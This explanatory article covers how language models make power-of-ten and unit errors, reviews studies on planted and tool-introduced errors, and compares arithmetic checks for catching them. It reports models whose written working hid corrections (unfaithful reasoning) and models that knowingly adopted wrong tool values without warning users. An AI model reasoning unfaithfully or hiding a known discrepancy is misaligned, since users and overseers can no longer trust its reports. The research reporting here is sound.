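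The data do not determine how strongly the errors are correlated. A version of the formula that assumes uncorrelated internal errors fitted about equally well, but Raju and Netrapalli preferred the other version because its values of *q* are easier to interpret. They offer their account as an alternative to the one in *Faith and Fate*. In their view, models can combine steps correctly but lose accuracy as noise builds up.

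Raju and Netrapalli measure accuracy by exact match, so the formula gives the chance of any mistake, however small. In a presentation of the work, they show a model adding 9,627,541,239 and 2,928,938,366. It answered 12,556,479,065 instead of 12,556,479,605, an error of 540, or about 0.000004 percent.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues found another way in which errors are not independent. In their running-total test, all models except the reasoning models made more new mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, an effect they call self-conditioning. A likely reason is that language models learn to continue a text in the most probable way, and a text full of mistakes makes another mistake more probable.

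Self-conditioning makes further errors more likely only after a first error, such as a missing zero, so it doesn't change the chance of making at least one. A model can also become less accurate because the text gets longer, and this does raise the chance of a first error. If the error rate rose steadily from 0.2 to 1 percent over 50 steps, the chance of at least one error would be about 26 percent, compared with 9.5 percent if the rate stayed at 0.2 percent.

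Deleting all but the most recent turns improved accuracy. This works for a running total, where each step needs only the previous result, but not for a calculation that needs earlier results. Telling models to recheck the total at every turn helped Gemma 3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context window sooner. It hardly helped the Qwen3 reasoning models, which sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

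### Planting a wrong number

To find out how often models recover, researchers plant a wrong number in a partial solution and let the model finish it. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, did this with 13 models and GSM8K word problems, using 100 problems for each type of change. In one test they replaced the result of a calculation with a wrong number. In another they rewrote a correct result in a different unit, such as 14,400 seconds instead of 240 minutes. The table shows the share of right final answers before and after each change:

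| Model | Wrong number planted | Unit changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% → 99% | 100% → 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% → 98% | 99% → 96% |
| Qwen3 235B | 99% → 96% | 100% → 93% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% → 95% | 98% → 95% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99% → 94% | 97% → 92% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 98% → 92% | 96% → 90% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% → 92% | 99% → 91% |
| Mistral Large | 97% → 89% | 97% → 96% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98% → 73% | 97% → 77% |
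| Ministral 8B | 98% → 69% | 95% → 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% → 61% | 87% → 80% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% → 39% | 85% → 74% |
| Ministral 3B | 80% → 22% | 83% → 50% |

The wrong number generally reduced accuracy more in smaller models. With it, the first eight models in the table still got at least 89 percent of the problems right, and only Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 3B got most of them wrong. With only 100 problems, differences of a few points between the large models may be due to chance.

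In one problem, the partial solution gave 42 + 14 as 54 instead of 56. GPT-4o mini halved the 54 and answered 27, when the correct answer was 28. In another problem, the partial solution gave 40 − 7 as 89. Gemini 3 Flash called this a typo and used 33, while Mistral Large redid the calculation without mentioning the error.

The results for units are harder to interpret, because the planted line was correct and some questions didn't specify a unit. On those questions, an answer in seconds could be right and still count as wrong. But some failures were real, such as when GPT-4o mini gave an answer in seconds to a question that asked for minutes.

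*Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) made small numerical changes at different points in correct solutions and found that errors near the end did the most damage. Arithmetic alone doesn't explain this, because a dropped zero in a chain of multiplications changes the result by the same factor wherever it occurs. Late errors may do more damage because the model has fewer steps left in which to correct them.

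### Do models notice larger errors more often?

In a 2024 experiment they did. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, took correct solutions by three models and added either 1 or 101 to a number that the final answer depended on. They then let the same model finish the solution. The table shows how often it still reached the right answer, with the small error first and the large one second:

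| Problem set | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 77% → 100% | 67% → 97% | 46% → 92% |
| ASDiv | 75% → 97% | 64% → 86% | 55% → 91% |
| SVAMP | 73% → 94% | 58% → 83% | 62% → 93% |
| GSM8K | 79% → 98% | 68% → 90% | 32% → 79% |

All three models recovered more often from the large error on every set of problems, but their working didn't always show a correction. On GSM8K, GPT-4 visibly corrected or recalculated the large error in 81 percent of cases. Claude 3 Opus did so in only 2 percent, although it reached the right answer in 90 percent. Its working usually went from a wrong number to a right answer with no explanation.

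Adding 101 to a number has about the same effect as an extra zero only when the number is about 11. It turns 50 into 151, about three times too large, and 1,000 into 1,101, only 10 percent too large. It also changes the digits, turning 20 into 121, which may look less natural in a word problem than the 200 produced by an extra zero. The experiment included no errors that made a number much too small, so it doesn't show how often models notice a dropped zero.

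Whether a model recovers from a wrong number may depend more on what it has already written than on the size of the error. In a further test, Yee and colleagues changed numbers by at most 3. On GSM8K, GPT-4 recovered 95 percent of the time when the wrong number was a bad copy of an earlier one. It recovered 79 percent of the time when the error was in a newly calculated result, but only 26 percent of the time when the same wrong result appeared twice. If the same is true of a dropped zero, the model has the best chance of catching it before using the number again.

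In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted errors in calculations of two to four steps and adjusted the later steps to match the wrong value. They used five types of error, including factors of exactly ten, wrong units and results that were too large by 1. They tested small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

Probes of the models' internal activity distinguished calculations with a planted error from correct ones almost perfectly. A probe trained only on the other four types of error also detected the factor-of-ten errors. But the models without a reasoning mode never expressed doubt in their replies, and the probes could not predict which final answers would be wrong. The share of right answers fell by 4 to 8 percentage points across all five types of error, from a starting level of 23 to 31 percent. This small fall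 doesn't show that these models could recover from a planted error, because they were usually wrong even without one.

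## Which checks catch a wrong factor, and which miss it?

A check can catch a power-of-ten error only if multiplying the answer by ten changes the result of the check. Some traditional arithmetic checks don't meet this condition. The examples below apply each check to 400 × 3,000, wrongly answered as 120,000 instead of 1,200,000.

### Estimating the size

The quickest check is to round each number to one digit times a power of ten, then multiply the digits and add the exponents. For example, 4 × 10² times 3 × 10³ is 12 × 10⁵, or 1,200,000, so an answer of 120,000 is ten times too small.

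The check also works when the numbers aren't round. Rounding to one digit changes a number by at most a factor of 1.5, so the estimate for a product of two numbers is within a factor of 2.25 of the true value. An answer that is ten times too large or too small differs from the estimate by a factor of at least 4.4. A cutoff of 3 therefore separates right answers from factor-of-ten errors. With six numbers, rounding to one digit could put the estimate off by a factor of 11. Rounding to two digits is safer because it keeps the estimate within a factor of 1.4.

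An even simpler test works for sums. The sum of two positive numbers lies between the larger number and twice the larger number, so 555,555 + 123,456 must be between 555,555 and 1,111,110. This rules out 1,790,115, 5,679,006 and 555,678,456, the three misaligned results from the earlier example. If the two numbers have the same number of digits, the test catches every sum that a model computes with one number shifted.

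In a longer calculation, each step needs its own estimate, because a later addition can hide a wrong factor.

### Counting digits

The product of an *m*-digit and an *n*-digit whole number has either *m* + *n* or *m* + *n* − 1 digits, so 400 × 3,000 should have seven or six. The wrong answer 120,000 has six digits, so a digit-count check misses the error.

The rule catches any shift of two or more places but often misses a shift of one. It misses a dropped digit whenever the correct product has the full *m* + *n* digits, which is the case for about 83 percent of products of two three-digit numbers.

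Checking the first digits of the two numbers being multiplied makes the rule stricter. If the first digits multiply to 10 or more, the product has *m* + *n* digits. Since 4 × 3 is 12, the answer to 400 × 3,000 has seven digits, and 120,000 fails. If you add 1 to each first digit and the results multiply to 10 or less, the product has *m* + *n* − 1 digits. These two tests determine the length for 66 of the 81 possible pairs of first digits. The other pairs, such as the two 3s in 317 × 317, need a closer estimate.

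### Remainders

Casting out nines, a check at least a thousand years old, compares remainders after division by 9. Adding a number's digits repeatedly until one digit is left gives its remainder (a 9 counts as 0). For 400 × 3,000, the remainders are 4 and 3, which multiply to 12, and 1 + 2 is 3. The digits of the wrong answer, 120,000, also add up to 3, so it passes the check.

Casting out nines cannot catch a missing or extra zero, because a zero adds nothing to the sum of the digits. Multiplying a number by 10 doesn't change its remainder when divided by 9, because 10 itself leaves a remainder of 1.

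The check is much better at finding wrong digits. It catches GPT-5.2's answer of 10,314 for 127 × 82, which leaves a remainder of 0 instead of 1. It also catches ChatGPT's 1,123,162 for 78,093 + 34,269, because the extra digit is a 1.

Dividing by 11 works better for misplaced zeros. Since 10 is one less than 11, multiplying by 10 turns a remainder *r* into 11 − *r*, and multiplying by 10 again turns it back into *r*. The correct answer, 1,200,000, leaves a remainder of 10, while 120,000 leaves 1 and 12,000 leaves 10. The check therefore catches shifts of one, three or five places but misses shifts of two, four or six.

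Comparing remainders after division by 7 catches shifts of one to five places, unless the correct answer is a multiple of 7. The powers of ten from 10 to 1,000,000 leave remainders of 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so only a shift of six places restores the original remainder. For example, 1,200,000 leaves 4 and 120,000 leaves 6. If the correct answer is a multiple of 7, the remainder is 0 however many zeros the model adds or drops, so the check misses the error. Division by 11 likewise misses these errors when the correct answer is a multiple of 11.

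The table shows how each check does on five wrong answers to 400 × 3,000:

| Check | 120,000 | 12,000 | 1,200 | 12,000,000 | 1,200,000,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded estimate | catches | catches | catches | catches | catches |
| Digit count | misses | catches | catches | catches | catches |
| Digit count with first digits | catches | catches | catches | catches | catches |
| Remainder by 9 | misses | misses | misses | misses | misses |
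| Remainder by 11 | catches | misses | catches | catches | misses |
| Remainder by 7 | catches | catches | catches | catches | misses |

Checking the remainder after dividing by 17 would catch every shift of up to 15 places unless the answer was a multiple of 17. But few people can do that in their heads, and a program that can might as well repeat the whole calculation.

### Checking units

None of these checks helps when the arithmetic is right and the unit is wrong, as in the problem of the carpenter's boards, where 11 × 330 really is 3630. Unit checking treats units as factors that multiply and cancel like numbers. A conversion becomes a fraction equal to 1, such as 1 m / 100 cm:

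11 boards × 330 cm/board × 1 m / 100 cm = 36.3 m.

The boards and the centimeters cancel, leaving meters. If the model leaves out the conversion, the result is in centimeters. If it turns the fraction upside down, the result is in cm²/m, which is clearly wrong. Checking only that the answer is a length isn't enough, because 3630 meters is also a length.

The same method catches the line of code that multiplied an area in square kilometers by a million, because the result is in square meters.

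Unit checking has two main gaps. It doesn't test the numbers, so it misses a dropped zero or a wrong conversion factor such as 1 m / 1,000 cm. It also depends on the labels being right. If a model reads 412,500 from a table and overlooks the heading "in thousands", it treats the figure as dollars in every later step, and the units still cancel. Writing "thousand dollars" as the unit helps only when the model has read the heading.

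### A missing zero in a published study

People make the same mistakes. A 2024 study of black plastic household items estimated that contaminated kitchen utensils could expose a person to 34,700 nanograms a day of the flame retardant BDE-209. It compared this with a US reference dose of 7,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight per day. For a 60-kilogram adult, that is 60 × 7,000 = 420,000 nanograms a day, but the study gave 42,000.

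The estimated exposure was 83 percent of the reference dose with the wrong figure and 8 percent with the right one. Liu, Brandsma and Schreder (2024), in *Corrigendum to ‘From e-waste to living space’*, withdrew the statement that exposure would "approach" the reference dose, but said the error did not affect the paper's overall conclusion. By then, according to Scientific American's *Flame Retardants in Black Plastic Spatulas Concern Scientists*, many people were considering wooden or metal utensils instead.

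Several of the checks would have missed this error. The answer should be five or six digits long, and 42,000 has five. Casting out nines never detects a factor of ten, and dividing by 7 misses this one because 420,000 is a multiple of 7. The units are right, since the kilograms cancel. A rounded estimate catches the error, because 6 × 7 is 42 and there are four more zeros to add. Dividing by 11 also catches it, since 420,000 leaves a remainder of 9 and 42,000 leaves 2.

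The exposure figure was also wrong. In a second *Corrigendum to ‘From e-waste to living space’*, Liu, Brandsma and Schreder (2025) reduced it from 34,700 to 7,900 nanograms a day because they had misinterpreted the formula. The mistake had made the figure 4.4 times too large, and checking the arithmetic could not have found it.

### What code tools fix

A code tool removes nearly all arithmetic errors if the model uses it, enters the right numbers and copies the result correctly. When Bie and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on long additions, it sometimes skipped the tool or miscopied the tool's output.

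Models also make mistakes when they copy a question's data into code. *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026) breaks down the errors Gemini 3.8 Flash made when it wrote programs to answer questions about network diagrams. In one version of the test, 101 of 506 programs were wrong. Of these, 53 calculated correctly from a wrongly transcribed network, only 9 had the right network but a wrong calculation, and 13 got both wrong. The rest didn't list the connections in a form that could be checked. Reading a diagram is harder than copying a number from a question, so transcription errors should be rarer in ordinary calculations. But *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that models also make mistakes when they copy long lists of numbers into code.

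If a model enters 40 × 3,000 instead of 400 × 3,000, the calculator correctly returns 120,000, and the answer will be wrong unless the model detects that this result is too small. Using code also leaves most unit errors uncorrected, as the test on medical formulas showed.

### Do models notice a wrong result from a tool?

Researchers test these checks by giving models a tool that returns wrong results. In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) wrote 300 short problems, such as 9 × (20 + 7), and showed five models a calculator's output. A broken version of the calculator changed one digit, reversed the sign, or added or removed digits to change the magnitude.

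| Model | Best score without a calculator | Correct calculator | Broken calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 85.3% | 98.7% | 22.7% |
| GPT-4 | 89.7% | 97.7% | 76.0% |
| Command-R | 63.3% | 86.3% | 16.0% |
| Command-R+ | 77.3% | 93.7% | 56.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 90.3% | 98.3% | 83.7% |

All five models did worse with the broken calculator than without a calculator. A warning that the tool might be wrong helped some of them a lot. When GPT-3.5 reasoned step by step, the warning raised its score from 46 to 81 percent.

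In a second test, the models only had to accept or reject the calculator's result. The error they caught most often was a reversed sign for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, a changed magnitude for GPT-3.5 and Command-R, and a wrong last digit for Command-R+. Rejection depended more on how many characters had changed than on how much the value had changed, so a dropped zero, which changes only one character, is likely to be harder to catch. All five models rejected far fewer wrong results when the correct answer was above a million.

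A similar test on newer models also found many failures. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models 300 single-step calculations and a tool for running code. They multiplied or divided every number in the tool's output by a hidden factor, and reversed the sign in half the problems. On average, the models gave the altered value as their answer in 35.5 percent of cases when the factor was between 1.01 and 2, and in 24.5 percent when it was between about 2 and 101. Given how the researchers drew the factors, about half of the larger ones were 10 or more.

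With the larger factors, Gemini 3.7 Flash gave the wrong value in 0.7 percent of cases and GPT-5.4 nano in 54.7 percent. The averages overstate how well models would catch a dropped zero, because they include wrong values with a reversed sign, and a dropped zero leaves the sign unchanged. With the smaller factors, the models adopted 56 percent of wrong values that kept their sign but only 15 percent of those with a reversed sign.

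Some models gave the wrong value even though their reasoning contained signs of the problem. When two Qwen reasoning models adopted a value changed by one of the smaller factors, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88 percent of runs for one model and 96 percent for the other, and often included the correct value. Across all 14 models, only about 1.6 percent of the final answers that adopted a wrong value from the code tool included a warning to the user. The prompt told the models to use the tool, which may partly explain why they adopted its values. Six of the models adopted 40.2 percent of the wrong outputs when they came from the tool, but 1.8 percent when the same outputs were presented as information from the user.

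Telling those six models to verify conflicting results reduced the 40.2 percent to 30.4 percent. *When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026) reports a smaller test in which a compulsory check did better. The test used 31 problems, each with one corrupted tool result. Without a check, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 72 percent right and Claude Sonnet 5 got 82 percent. Both got 100 percent when the program always asked them to reconsider before finishing. When checking was optional, they scored between 79 and 85 percent, largely because they often didn't check.

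The perfect scores probably overstate the benefit. The problems were easy enough to solve without a tool. The fault also occurred only once, so in 11 of 55 cases the model repeated the same call and received the correct value. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026), a study of data analysis, also found that a second attempt works well against a one-time fault, but that models still adopt wrong answers when the fault affects the check too. A miscopied input is more like a repeated fault, because running the same code again gives the same wrong result.

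### Asking again, or asking several models

Repeating a question helps catch random errors. If a model drops a zero in 1 percent of its answers and each attempt is independent, the error will appear in at least two of three attempts only about 0.03 percent of the time. But if the model misreads a table heading every time, all three attempts will give the same wrong answer.

Addition errors may include both random and repeatable errors. Carry errors look largely random, but a model that misaligns a sum because of the numbers' length may do so again. Bie and colleagues didn't test this by repeating questions.

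For rough estimates, asking again barely helps. Fortuna and Bertalanič collected 2.5 million answers to Fermi problems from their 15 models and split the log ratio of each answer into three parts:

log ratio = μ + *c* + *u*,

where μ is the model's average error over all questions, *c* is its additional error on this question, and *u* varies from one attempt to the next. Averaging many attempts reduces only *u*. For the typical model, *c* accounted for 90.6 percent of the variance and *u* for the rest.

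This means that repeated answers add very little information. If a share ρ of the variance is common to all attempts, *N* attempts are worth only

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.906, 30 attempts are worth 1.1. In practice, averaging 30 answers reduced the typical model's error by 1.7 percent. If each model's errors on a question had been equally likely to go either way, the reduction would have been 74 to 79 percent.

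Using different models helped a little more. A team of five similarly accurate models had 6.6 percent less error than teams that used only one of the five, but no mixed team was significantly better than a team that used only the most accurate model. Different models tended to err in the same direction on the same questions. Letting copies of a model discuss their answers reduced the spread of a team's answers by 93 percent but the team's error by only about 2 percent, including the gain from averaging. Agreement after a discussion is therefore very weak evidence that an estimate is right.

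When the models listed the factors and a program multiplied them, the share of answers more than 100 times too large or too small rose from 51.5 to 66.9 percent. The factors were wrong, and even an exact product of several wrong factors can be further off than a single guess.

All these models were openly available, had at most 72 billion parameters and ran without a reasoning mode, so larger reasoning models may behave differently. The results also concern estimates. A second model is more likely to correct the first in a calculation, where the question contains all the necessary information.

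### Asking for a range

Another check is to ask the model how sure it is. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) asked small models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku for ranges that should contain the answer to a Fermi problem with a stated probability. The 99 percent ranges contained the answer about 65 percent of the time. Asking for more certainty hardly changed how often the ranges were right. GPT-4o mini's 90 percent ranges contained the answer 63 percent of the time, and its 99 percent ranges did so 64 percent of the time.

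A tester who has similar questions with known answers can correct the ranges. For each known answer *y* and range from *L* to *U*, the tester calculates

*s* = max(*L* − *y*, *y* − *U*),

which is positive if the answer falls outside the range. With 500 known answers and a target of 99 percent, the tester sorts the 500 values of *s*, takes the 496th smallest, and widens every new range by that amount at both ends. This brought the models' ranges close to the stated 99 percent. The test recorded answers as powers of ten, so widening a range by 2 extends it by a factor of 100 in each direction. The corrected range is honest, but it may be too wide to reveal a factor-of-ten error.

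### A procedure, cheapest checks first

A person who wants to check a model's numerical answer can work through these steps:

1. Round the numbers to one digit and estimate each multiplication or division. Recalculate any result that differs from its estimate by more than a factor of three.
2. Write the unit next to every number, including words such as "thousands", and see whether the units cancel to give the one the question asks for. Check the original table heading.
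3. Compare the result with something familiar. An area on Earth can't be larger than the Earth's surface.
4. Run the calculation as code. Compare the numbers in the code with those in the question, and the program's output with the model's final answer.
5. Ask a different model in a new conversation, without showing it the first answer. If the two disagree, find out why.
6. If the number matters, have someone rework it from the original source, including the choice of formula.

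Software that checks thousands of answers can start with step 4, because repeating a calculation exactly costs a computer almost nothing.
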